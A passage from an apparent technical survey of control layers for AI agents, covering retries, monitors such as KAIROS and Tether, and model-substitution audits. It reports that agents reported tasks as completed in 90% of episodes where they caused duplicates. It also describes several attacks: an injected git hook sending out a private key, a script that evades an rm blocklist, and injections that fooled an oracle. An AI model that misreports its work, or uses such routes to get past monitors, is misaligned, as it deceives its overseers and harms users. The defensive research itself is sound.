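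The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. Among retries after a late request, none of the 432 that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In another 56, the agent had sent the first attempt without a key, and 68% of those retries caused a duplicate. Both retries with a newly invented key also caused duplicates.

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, give a general rule for when a retry is justified. Let *W* be the set of all situations consistent with what the caller has observed and what the provider guarantees. A retry *a* is justified if

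Protected(*a*) ∨ ∀*w* ∈ *W*: Ended(*w*) ∧ NoEffect(*w*)

Either the retry carries a key that prevents a second effect, or the original request has ended without an effect in every possible situation. If the caller has checked an unreliable record and found nothing, three situations remain possible. The table gives the number of effects that each choice eventually produces:

| Choice | Original never ran | Original still running | Original finished but not yet visible |
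|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retry with a different key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Don't retry | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Some models reuse the original key less reliably than others. Liu and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models how the original key worked and then showed them a second, invalid key. The Sol and Terra models used the original key every time. Luna used it in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labelled the invalid key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". A control layer can avoid this weakness by choosing the key itself and attaching it to every attempt.

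The key works with only one provider, and only for as long as that provider stores it, which is 24 hours in the service that Liu and colleagues describe. After that, the layer would again need proof that the original request had ended without an effect. The customer also has to trust the provider to enforce the key as advertised. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a provider that ignored the key performed the effect twice in all 50 variants.

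### Holding back conflicting work

Without a usable key, the layer may have to leave an outcome unknown for some time, and the agent will probably keep working. In Li's experiments, agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes where they had caused a duplicate, so the layer can't rely on the agent to notice the problem.

During this period, the hold in Majid's contract blocks any action that could repeat the uncertain one or that depends on its result. In his example, a company changes agent providers after a supplier's confirmation goes missing. The new runtime has no record of the earlier order and proposes the same purchase under a new identifier. The host blocks it because the new identifier doesn't show what happened to the first order, which may already be on its way.

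If a new identifier could lift the hold, any agent could escape it, deliberately or not, by describing the purchase again. OPCP has this weakness because it recognizes a repeat only by its key. A written warning to the model is not enough either. DeepSeek Harness tells the model that an outcome is unknown and advises against an unsafe retry, but Majid notes that a replacement model might not follow the advice.

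By default, the hold covers every external action in the run. The host may narrow it only if it can verify which actions conflict without relying on the runtime's report. Lookups that can't repeat the effect may go ahead with separate authorization. In the example, one such lookup finds the original order in the purchasing system, and the host cancels the second proposal. If the lookup had established that no order existed, the host would still have had to reassess the proposal before releasing it.

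A wide hold can stop a lot of legitimate work, and some outcomes may never become clear. Majid therefore lets an authorized person make an exception for specified work. The host records who made the exception and on what evidence, but the outcome stays unknown. Two unrelated runs can also propose the same purchase, and a hold on one doesn't automatically cover the other.

### Accounting for every payment

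A company that stops an agent may need to know which payments have already gone through and whether any still could. *TrustBound* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows what it would take to answer both questions with certainty. In its example, an agent requests a $200 hotel payment, the provider's reply doesn't arrive, and the company pauses the agent, but the payment may still complete minutes later.

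Their payment service keeps a journal, *J*, of payments. It records each payment there before granting the right to execute it. Let *R* be the set of payments that could still execute and *E* the set that have executed. When the business wants to close its books, the service raises a fence, after which it adds nothing to the journal and grants no more rights. From then on, *J* is fixed and

*R* ∪ *E* ⊆ *J*

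The reason is that the service grants a right only to a payment already in the journal, and a payment can execute only by using up its right. The fence doesn't cancel the hotel payment, which remains in *R* until it either completes or becomes permanently impossible. Once *R* is empty, no more payments can follow. If the provider's reports are also truthful, then for every payment *i*,

*i* ∈ *E* ⇔ *i* ∈ *J* and the provider reports *i* as paid

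Nandi and colleagues proved this in Lean, but the proof assumes the provider is truthful. Its reports must refer to the right payments, and a payment it reports as cancelled must never execute later, not even through the provider's own recovery process. If the provider reported the hotel payment as cancelled and then charged for it, both answers would be wrong, because the service relies on such reports to decide that *R* is empty.

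The proof also assumes complete mediation, meaning that every payment goes through the service. To show why this assumption is needed, Nandi and colleagues simulated two runs, one of which included a payment that bypassed the service. The reports on the payments that did go through the service were identical, although the total was 200 cents in one run and 300 in the other. Signing the reports would not have helped, because a signature identifies who made a report but can't show what is missing from it.

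Truthful replies can also cause problems if the service processes them in the wrong order. In an early test, one worker process read that a payment was pending and then paused. A second worker recorded that the payment had finished. When the first worker resumed and recorded its older reading, the service treated the two reports as contradictory and could never finalize the accounts. Nandi and colleagues fixed this by preventing older readings from being recorded after newer ones. They evaluated the service only with a simulated provider that was truthful by design, so the assumption that real providers are truthful remains untested.

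### False replies

A false reply can mislead the control layer before it approves an action as well as after. In Agenra's example of the emailed report, Shivakumar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls the directory can make it return a different address for Alice. Agenra would still approve the email because the address came from the designated lookup, so the attacker would receive the report even though the monitor had enforced its policy correctly.

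Specifying in the policy which source to believe doesn't make that source accurate. A reviewer who sees the actual address might notice the change. A control layer that compares the directory with a second source might also detect it, unless the attacker controls both.

A false or empty acknowledgement can leave the layer as uncertain as a timeout would. *AI Harness* (2026) examined this by removing an agent system's step for verifying effects. The system then received the same acknowledgement whether the service had made the change or done nothing. Retrying could make the change twice, and moving on meant that nobody could confirm it had been made. If a provider's "success" message doesn't show whether the change was made, the layer should record the outcome as unknown until it has better evidence.

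The layer can catch some false replies by comparing them with its own records. Nandi and colleagues' service accepts a report that money has arrived only if it had already prepared a command to collect that payment. It also does not close the books if two final reports conflict. Neither check would catch a false report that matched a prepared command and that the provider never contradicted. The customer would need another source, such as a bank statement, to discover that the money had not arrived.

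### Errors that may hide a filter

Model providers can also return errors without giving the cause. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent running on Kimi K2.5, a model hosted by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers asked the agent about a study of topics that language models refuse to discuss, and about the 20-year sentence given to the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The agent found the information and began to prepare its answers, but they repeatedly broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred". When a researcher asked it to help find the cause, it started the answer again, but the same error cut it off.

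*Agents of Chaos* attributes the errors to interference by the provider. That is the more likely explanation, because the replies kept failing on politically sensitive subjects after the model had gathered what it needed. But an ordinary fault could produce the same message. To help tell the two apart, a customer could send similar requests about harmless subjects at the same times and compare the failure rates. A consistent difference would suggest a filter, though it wouldn't reveal what the filter blocks.

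Other providers disclose more. During the tests of coding agents in *Permission Denied* (2026), providers refused some requests and passed others to a fallback model. In 38 trials with Claude Opus 5, the provider refused a request and stated that safety measures had flagged the message for a cybersecurity topic. The refusal ended all 38 trials. The customer still loses the work, but knows that sending the same request again is unlikely to help.

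After an error, a request to the model provider is usually safer to retry than a request to a tool provider, unless one of the model provider's own server tools has already acted. The greater danger with a model provider error is that the agent stops halfway through a job, for example after cancelling one supplier's order and before placing the replacement.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) proposes a remedy for opaque agent systems in general, with a "Decentralized AI Platform" for managing agents, hardware-signed logs of their decisions, and a separate body that checks results before release. The logs could record where a reply broke off. But if the model ran on an outside provider's ordinary service, the logs would contain the same unexplained error that the customer received.

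A control layer can block what a model proposes, but it can't make a provider return a proposal. In tests, the authorization gateway in *aiAuthZ* (2026) stopped every attack that had got past the models. But *aiAuthZ* marks "silent censorship", one of the failures it lists from *Agents of Chaos*, as out of scope.

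## Harm that permitted actions can still do

Even if every external action passes through the control layer, every tool matches its description and every reply is true, an agent can still do harm through actions that the layer reasonably permits. How much of that harm the layer could prevent depends on what it can observe and on which rules anyone could enforce by watching actions as they happen.

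### Which rules a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it before a step that would break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. He proved that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing must never happen.

Such a rule judges each run of the program on its own, and a run that breaks it does so at a definite step, after which nothing can put matters right. Let σ be a run, σ[..*i*] its first *i* steps, and P(σ) the statement that the run is acceptable. Then

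¬P(σ) ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ: ¬P(σ[..*i*]τ)

An unacceptable run begins with a sequence of steps that stays unacceptable whatever steps τ follow. The monitor has to stop the program before it completes that sequence.

One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it reads a file. A monitor enforcing this rule needs only two states. It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" at the first read, after which it allows everything except sending.

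Other reasonable rules fall outside this class. A monitor can stop a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except delivering, but it can't make the seller deliver, because at any moment the delivery might still come. Likewise, a control layer can block a second purchase order but can't ensure that the agent ever places the first. A monitor can't enforce even some safety properties, such as "nobody waits longer than ten seconds", because it can't stop time from passing.

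Rules about information flow fail for a different reason. Suppose an agent reads a salary file and then sends a colleague the single word "yes". Whether that word reveals anything about the file depends on what the agent would have sent if the file had been different, which can't be determined from a single run. Schneider concludes that monitors can prevent leaks only by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading, which also blocks harmless messages.

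### Holding actions until more evidence arrives

Schneider's monitors can only allow a step or stop the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes monitors that can also suppress and insert actions. With these two abilities, a monitor can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them once the series turns out to be legitimate.

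A monitor that can hold actions and release them later enforces strictly more than safety properties. For example, a rule might require that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. A monitor that can only stop the program can't enforce this rule properly, because the first action breaks the rule for now but an audit may still follow. A monitor that can hold actions waits for the audit and then releases them all. This method works for rules under which a valid run repeatedly reaches points where the run so far satisfies the rule, since the monitor can release the held actions at those points.

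A monitor can't simulate an action and decide later whether to allow it if the action needs an outside system. For example, it can't pretend to send an email, let the program receive the answer, and then decide that the email should never have been sent. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) notes that delay can change the meaning of interactive programs, which need an action to return a value before they continue. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues) distinguishes actions a mechanism can prevent from those it can only observe. A customer's mechanism can prevent a request to a tool provider, but it can at best observe what the provider does afterwards.

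*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. It runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and monitors the agent's connections to the project folder and the network. In the paper's example, the agent follows a setup guide whose steps include installing a hook, a script that runs whenever someone commits code. Many legitimate projects need one, so refusing the installation would break ordinary work. KAIROS instead writes the hook to a separate copy of the folder and lets the agent continue. When the agent commits code, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. The monitor blocks that request, and the hook never reaches the real folder.

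For each effect, the monitor asks three things in order:

1. Does a rule forbid it? If so, refuse.
2. Do the values that steer it, such as the recipient or the command, come from a trusted source?
3. May the data it carries go to that destination?

If the second and third answers are yes, the monitor releases the effect. Otherwise it leaves the decision to an "oracle", which was a second language model in the experiments but could be a person. Until the oracle decides, file changes go to the copy. If a request changes something and the agent doesn't need the answer, the monitor holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply. If a request fetches content, the agent needs the real reply, so the oracle has to decide before the request goes out.

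On AgentDojo, with the older GPT-4.1 as both agent and oracle, KAIROS reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues made the monitor refuse everything it would have deferred, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. This change removed both the waiting and the oracle, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from later evidence and how much from asking a second model.

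Waiting reduces task completion in longer jobs. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded in 1.7% of cases, but the agent completed only 37.1% of its tasks under attack, compared with a published 55.5% without a defence. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. On a third benchmark, an attacker who rewrote the injections over several rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's.

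All three benchmarks simulate their tools, so an adapter replaced the virtual machine. The results therefore measure the monitor's decisions but do not test the isolation. In separate timings, the isolation added about 1.9 milliseconds to a file operation and 1.2 to a network request.

### A valid entry for the wrong amount

Waiting for later evidence doesn't help if that evidence looks normal too. Suppose an invoice lists goods at $1,000, tax at $200 and a total of $1,200, and an agent records a debt to the supplier of $1,000. The agent is allowed to post to this ledger, the company has approved the supplier, the amount is under the limit, and the debits equal the credits. The ledger stores exactly what the agent sent and correctly confirms it, but the company's books now understate the debt by $200.

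A check on where values come from might not help. KAIROS treats a value as trusted if it matches one from a trusted source, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If the policy lists the invoice as a trusted source, $1,000 passes because the invoice contains that figure. An invented amount of $1,020 would not match, and the monitor would defer it.

"The debt must equal the invoice total" is a safety property, so Schneider's theorem doesn't rule it out, and a control layer could enforce it. But the layer would need to get the total from a source other than the agent, such as a structured electronic invoice, because an agent that misread the invoice could supply the same wrong figure for the comparison. Somebody would also have to think of this rule beforehand, as well as rules for entries in the wrong account or month.

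The same problem arises in software work when an agent damages code in a file it has permission to edit. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) examined two coding-agent benchmarks and found that 28.2% of the recorded runs in one and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by reading the content. It concludes that no formal monitor can handle those runs and suggests adding a language model to classify such actions, but any guarantee would then depend on the model classifying them correctly.

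### The same command with a different effect

General shell tools make even the action itself hard to identify, because the policy receives only a line of text. In *Tether*, an agent runs three commands:

1. `curl --json @scratch/report.txt https://api.github.com` uploads a harmless report.
2. `cp data/servers.csv scratch/report.txt` overwrites the report with a confidential inventory.
3. The first command again, character for character.

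The first upload is fine and the second leaks the inventory. A rule that matches command strings has to treat them alike.

String matching also fails when the forbidden command is inside a file. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an MCP server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but rejects dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can write a script containing `rm` with the first tool and run it with the second, because the command that runs the script contains nothing on the forbidden list. In a sample of 100 MCP servers, Zha and colleagues reproduced 19 of 20 reported problems that required a combination of tools. None of the 19 harmful effects occurred when they ran only the last tool in each chain, so a review of that tool alone could easily have approved it.

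Tether judges a command by what it does. It runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It uses these records to infer a short list of actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both. Files carry labels, so the `cp` command marks the report as sensitive, and Tether then blocks the second upload. The label would also carry over through a chain of temporary copies.

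Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from the two benchmarks and compared Tether with Auto Mode, the language-model monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code:

| Monitor | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Ordinary runs blocked (of 1,590) |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 | 74 |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 | 155 |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's policy | 307 | 55 |

Auto Mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, whose behaviour the command line doesn't reveal. Tether's perfect score is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the comparison includes only runs in which Tether could trace and model every step, which leaves out background processes and database queries. Sistla and colleagues also refined the policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the score doesn't show much about how a first-draft policy would do on unfamiliar work.

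Tether can prove properties of the policy in Lean, but the proofs depend on Tether inferring the right actions from the system calls. When the team had an agent attack an early version, 40% of the attempts succeeded, partly because the tracing missed hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none of the attempts succeeded.

Tracing also errs by being too cautious. If an agent searches the whole disk for a word, Tether records that the agent has read every secret file on it, and may block the agent's later actions. Like AgentBouncer, Tether can't trace what happens on another company's server.

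### Secrets in ordinary arguments

An agent may have permission to read a confidential note and separate permission to post to a web address. If it reads the note and pastes the text into the post, each call is permitted. Liu's eight invariants govern single calls and explicit transfers. Liu tested this case with real MCP servers in an isolated network, covering 132 combinations of workflow and control. A script again made the calls.

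Liu compared per-call grants with two stronger controls, session budgets and handles. A session budget withdraws the agent's right to send data outward once it has read something sensitive. A handle is an identifier that stands for data held by the control layer. The agent asks the layer to move a handle's contents to a destination, and the layer checks the label first. In a "sealed read", the agent receives the handle but not the text.

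| Workflow | Grants for each call | Session budget | Handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a secret to a permitted private file | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then send an unrelated note | Completed | Refused | Completed |
| Read a secret, then send it out | Leaked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Send out a secret that the agent already knows | Leaked | Blocked | Leaked |
| Send out a secret whose label is missing or wrong | Leaked | Leaked | Leaked |

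The first two rows show the drawback of the session budget. It stops leaks by refusing outward messages regardless of their content, so it also refuses the unrelated note. The budget is a modern form of Schneider's "no send after a file read" rule. In a separate scripted test, a similar budget stopped an agent from sending a partner a meeting summary because the agent had earlier read a calendar.

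Handles let the legitimate work continue and added less than a third of a millisecond to a file copy. But they protect only text that the agent doesn't already have. Sealed reads also blocked a legitimate request to display the classified note. They would likewise block an agent that has to summarize a note or answer a question about it, so handles suit tasks where the agent moves data without needing to understand it.

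### Tracking data through the agent

Two designs from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, try to let the agent use data while tracking where it goes. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads anything untrusted. For "send the accountant this month's invoice total", the program might find the invoices, have a second, isolated model extract the amounts, add them up and email the result. Text hidden in an invoice could falsify an amount, but it couldn't add a step that emails someone else. CaMeL also records the restrictions on each value and checks them before the value leaves the system. Fides labels the data in the agent's planner by confidentiality and trustworthiness, and applies fixed rules based on those labels.

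Both approaches restrict what the agent can do. When Hempel and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, attacks succeeded in 0.2% of cases, but the agent completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks. They left CaMeL out of the open-ended benchmark because it fixes its program before it is clear which steps the task will need. Labels in a planner can also spread too far. Once the planner has read one untrusted page, everything it does afterwards is labelled untrusted, and a strict policy may stop it from saving a summary of that page to a local file.

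Later systems have tried to make the tracking finer or less intrusive. AgentFlow, a 2026 design by the Agenra team, adds rules about the whole path data takes and allows controlled release of labelled data. FORGE follows influence through a graph of events. These systems all need some access to the agent's workings, which a company using a closed agent may not have.

KAIROS doesn't need that access because it compares text at the boundary. It keeps the words that the agent has read from sensitive sources and looks for them in whatever the agent sends, so it would miss a secret that had been translated or encoded. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent won't disguise data deliberately. If it does, they promise only confinement, meaning that the agent's effects still have to pass the monitor. With these designs, a customer therefore has to choose between close tracking and keeping the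 agent a black box.

### Sending a document to the model provider

When an agent uses a hosted model, the runtime sends the model provider whatever the tools have read, so the agent discloses data before it proposes anything. In practice, permission to read a document becomes permission to disclose it to the provider. Majid's contract therefore treats the transfer as an external action that needs its own authorization.

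Some designs do not try to stop leaks through requests to the model provider. KAIROS decrypts and logs this traffic, then releases it, assuming that the provider is not working with the attacker. Hempel and colleagues point out that running the model inside the isolated machine would remove the need for this assumption. The rule against sending after reading also depends on whether these requests count as sending. Schneider warned that a definition of "send" has to include every way a program can send, however hidden. Counting requests to the model would prevent an agent with a hosted model from continuing to work after it reads a file, but excluding them would exempt its busiest outbound connection from the rule.

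A control layer can itself disclose data, as Oswal (2026) points out in *Separating Disclosure from Authorization*. A company that sends an email's full details to an outside policy service has disclosed them even if the service forbids the email. If the service also writes them to a permanent audit log, every future auditor can read them. Oswal's system sends only the information a rule needs. For a rule on whether an agent may write to people outside the company, that is the recipient's domain, not the name before the @ sign, the subject or the text. The log stores a hash of the full details, so an auditor who later obtains them can confirm that they match.

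That solution only partly works for model providers. A policy service can work with just a domain name, but a model that has to summarize a contract needs the contract itself. The customer can remove names and figures that don't matter to the task, use sealed reads so that the model receives only a handle, or run a model on its own machines, but has to do so before the request goes out.

Once a permitted action has sent a document to a provider, the control layer can no longer block or undo the disclosure. A wrong purchase order, by contrast, can be cancelled to stop the goods. The control layer can send a deletion request, and the provider may well comply, but the confirmation comes from the same black box that holds the copy. Deletion also has no effect on what people have already read.

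### What a human reviewer can catch

A person can notice some things that a formal rule misses, provided the approval screen shows them. A reviewer who sees the $1,000 entry beside the invoice has a fair chance of spotting the missing tax, but almost none if the screen shows only the entry. For the repeated `curl` command, the reviewer needs to know that the report now contains the inventory, which the command doesn't show. KAIROS gives its oracle this kind of information by stating where each value came from, for example that a recipient came from a bill and not from the user's message.

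The number of requests is also a problem. In ordinary AgentDojo runs, KAIROS's policy settled 83% of effects by itself. The oracle approved all but one of the rest, and its one refusal was a mistake. A person in its place would have decided about one effect in six and never found an attack. Sistla and colleagues warn that, because real attacks are rare, most of what a monitor blocks will be harmless. If one run in a thousand were hostile and a monitor blocked 4.7% of ordinary runs, as Tether did, a reviewer would get about 47 false alarms for each real attack and would probably pay less attention to the later alarms.

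Liu used a scripted operator, and Hempel and colleagues ran their tests without human intervention, so neither study measured how well people review an agent's actions. Liu adds that a valid approval record shows that nobody altered the approval, but not that anyone reviewed the action. For preventing disclosure to a model provider, the timing of the review matters more than the reviewer's attention. If the agent asks for approval only when it proposes to email a contract, the provider has already received the contract. A reviewer who is meant to protect the contract therefore has to decide before the agent reads it.

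## Testing from outside which model answered

A company usually designs its control layer around a particular model. The company tests that model on its own tasks, then writes a policy based on the results that requires a manager's approval for some actions and allows the rest. If a provider or relay later answers with a different model, the policy stays the same, but the test results behind it no longer apply.

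In Liu's and Khan's experiments, some models pursued an attacker's goal or set off a leak during an approval pause, and others never did. A control layer can block a forbidden action whichever model proposes it. But it may let through a permitted action with the wrong content, such as the $1,000 ledger entry, and a weaker model will probably propose more such actions.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared official services with three "shadow APIs", relays that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service and about 37% through the relays. Under one known attack, the model's answers also scored 0.90 for harmfulness through the official service and about 0.67 through the relays. A company that ran its safety tests through a relay and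 then moved to the official service would have underestimated the risk.

The same researchers tested 24 endpoints (addresses at which services offer a model) with a fingerprinting tool, which estimates which model is running from its answers to a fixed set of questions. At 11 endpoints, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised, which is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it. The tool also identified the model at all three relays as genuine Gemini 2.5 Flash, although its medical accuracy there had more than halved. A company's test results may therefore no longer hold even when the tool confirms the model's name.

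### What a sample of replies can show

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 paper on auditing model services, defines model substitution as covertly using a different model from the one the provider advertises and bills for. A provider can also do this for only some requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. If *P* is the distribution of replies from the genuine model, *R* the distribution from the substitute, and ε the fraction of requests that go to the substitute, the customer receives replies from

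*Q* = (1 − ε)*P* + ε*R*

An honest service has ε = 0. A single reply rarely shows whether a service is honest, because many models could have written it. The customer therefore has to collect a batch of replies and test whether the batch could plausibly have come from *P*.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared two sets of replies to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. Their test measures how closely the replies agree, position by position. It rejects the claim that the two sources are the same if replies from different sets agree less than replies from the same set, by more than chance would explain. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models.

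A flag from this test does not prove substitution, because the provider might instead have added a watermark or quantized the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers that define a trained model) less precisely to save money. However, Gao and colleagues found that some endpoints were further from the released weights than a different model would have been.

That test needs several replies to each prompt, which a dishonest provider might notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one. The customer runs a trusted copy of the model and generates 100 replies to the same prompt. The customer then uses the copy to score how predictable the words in each reply are, and notes where the service's reply ranks among the 100. If the service is using the same model, that rank is equally likely to fall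 anywhere, so over 100 prompts the ranks should spread evenly. The test was good at detecting different models and reasonably good at detecting heavily quantized ones, but neither it nor the earlier test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral. Zhu and colleagues didn't try it against a provider that knows the method.

Both tests have trouble with honest services that have small differences. One service dropped the space at the start of every reply, and the 2024 test flagged it in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

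A more common difficulty is that many providers put a hidden system prompt, a set of standing instructions, in front of the customer's request. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added three different system prompts, one of them a single space, to each of five models without changing the weights. The 2024 test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank test did so in 8.

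### API-TAIL, step by step

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that accounts for these legitimate differences. They reasoned that a provider's settings affect all of its replies, whereas partial substitution adds individual replies that look odd for the claimed model. Their test first adjusts for the shift common to all replies, then counts the odd ones that remain.

It starts by scoring each reply. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The customer runs the claimed model on its own hardware and feeds it the service's reply, one token at a time. Let *q*ₜ(*T*) be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually appears at position *t*. Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more or less common. The surprise of that token is

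*s*ₜ(*T*) = −log *q*ₜ(*T*)

Some surprise is normal, especially where many continuations would be reasonable. The test therefore subtracts the surprise that the model would expect at that position, *H*ₜ(*T*), and divides the total by its standard deviation. With σₜ²(*T*) for the variance at each position, the score of a whole reply is

*z*(*T*) = Σₜ (*s*ₜ(*T*) − *H*ₜ(*T*)) / √(Σₜ σₜ²(*T*))

Suppose a reply has a total surprise of 40, the expected total under the model is 28, and the variances add up to 9. Then *z* = (40 − 28)/3 = 4, which would be very unusual for a reply that the model generated.

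Next, the test fits one temperature to the whole batch. It tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and picks the one at which the scores add up to as close to zero as possible. This fitted value, *T̂*, need not be the provider's real temperature. It absorbs much of the effect of other settings as well, such as a penalty for repeating words. For a batch of *N* replies, the test then counts those that still score above 3:

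*K* = #{*r* ≤ *N* : *z*ᵣ(*T̂*) > 3}

An honest service will produce a few of these outliers, so the customer needs to know how many are too many. Mei and colleagues generated replies from the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations, including different temperatures, repetition penalties and levels of precision, and a default system prompt. For each configuration, they found the number of outliers that batches of these replies exceeded no more than 5% of the time, and they used the largest of these numbers as the threshold. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, a service was flagged if more than 7 of 200 replies were outliers.

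### False alarms and missed substitutes

Mei and colleagues tried the test on 26 endpoints that they considered honest, all serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it. They judged honesty from the providers' published information and a short probe, since they couldn't look inside the services either. The highest false-alarm rate was 0.069, and at most endpoints the rate was below 0.01. A company that audited the worst endpoint every week would get three or four false alarms a year.

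To measure power, the chance of catching a dishonest service, they built batches in which about 10% of the replies came from a real substitute. The table gives the share of 200-request audits that caught the substitution:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
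| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

Statistical power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The two earlier tests, when adapted to tolerate the same range of honest configurations, caught no 10% substitutions in the short-reply settings used for the comparison.

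All three weak results involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. The test had no power in the worst case, which was long replies from the developer's own platform. Doubling the requests didn't help, and even with a quarter of the replies substituted it caught only 7%. The same older model was much easier to catch when it came from an outside provider, so detection can depend on how a provider serves the substitute as well as on which model it is.

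The test also raises false alarms outside the 26 endpoints. It flagged one provider, which documents that it adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, although there was no sign that the provider had replaced the model. The result also depends on anticipating what honest providers do. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalty settings from their configurations, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%.

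An audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But the customer must have the claimed model's weights, because the test needs the model's probability for every possible next token. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore run it on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. The rank test has the same limitation.

### Closed models need an official reference

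For a closed model, a customer can compare a relay's answers with those from the developer's official service. *KBF* (2026) does this with factual questions near the edge of a model's knowledge, where each model tends to have its own pattern of right and wrong answers. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. The questions look like ordinary requests because a relay that recognizes a test can forward it to the genuine model and answer everything else with a cheaper one.

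*AgentProv* compares tool choices instead of text. It offers a model several tools that would do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one the model picks. With 20 such tasks and 50 attempts at each, it told nine OpenAI models apart in all 36 pairings. It was also wrong in only one of the 15 system-prompt cases where the text tests gave wrong results. A difference in tool choice is closer to what the owner of a control layer cares about, since the layer deals with tool calls. But the test is weaker against dilution, because a relay could answer 60% of requests with GPT-5.4-mini and still pass as GPT-5.4.

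In a long conversation, a dishonest relay can answer the first few turns with the genuine model and then switch to a cheaper one. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with each request, so the relay can still save a lot by switching late. Tian (2026) calculated in *Contagious Fingerprints* that switching after the fourth of eight turns would save 52% to 61% of the cost. The substitute is also harder to detect because it picks up the style of the earlier replies. After such a switch, the rate at which a classifier recognized that DeepSeek's replies did not come from Claude Sonnet fell from 97% to 72%.

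Asking the model to flip a coin or pick a number still exposed substitutes, but it also wrongly flagged models that had not been replaced, including one Gemma model that failed the test every time. A model's answers drift as a conversation grows, so they no longer match a reference collected in fresh conversations.

Tian's solution, LINEUP, sends the same conversation to the official service several times and checks whether the relay's reply stands out from the official ones. A classifier scores how much each reply resembles the claimed model. Leaving ties aside, let *m* be the number of official replies, *b* the number of those that resemble the model less than the relay's reply does, and *V* a random number between 0 and 1. Then

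*u* = (*b* + *V*)/(*m* + 1)

If the relay is honest, *u* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A small value suggests a substitute, but one turn is weak evidence, because with four official replies, an honest relay's reply will be the least typical of the five one time in five. LINEUP therefore combines the values from several turns. After four turns, it caught 81% of substitutes with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%, and the cost was about 45 cents for Claude Sonnet.

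The official replies have to be recent. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days late, and the test rejected 3 of 24 genuine Sonnet conversations. The main experiments used chat, whereas an agent's conversation is full of tool results.

All of these methods require access to the official service, which many people who use relays don't have because of price, payment or location. Customers who buy directly from the developer have no independent reference against which to check the official service. Comparing today's replies with last month's may reveal a change, but it can't establish which model was running on either date.

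### Twenty relays tested twice

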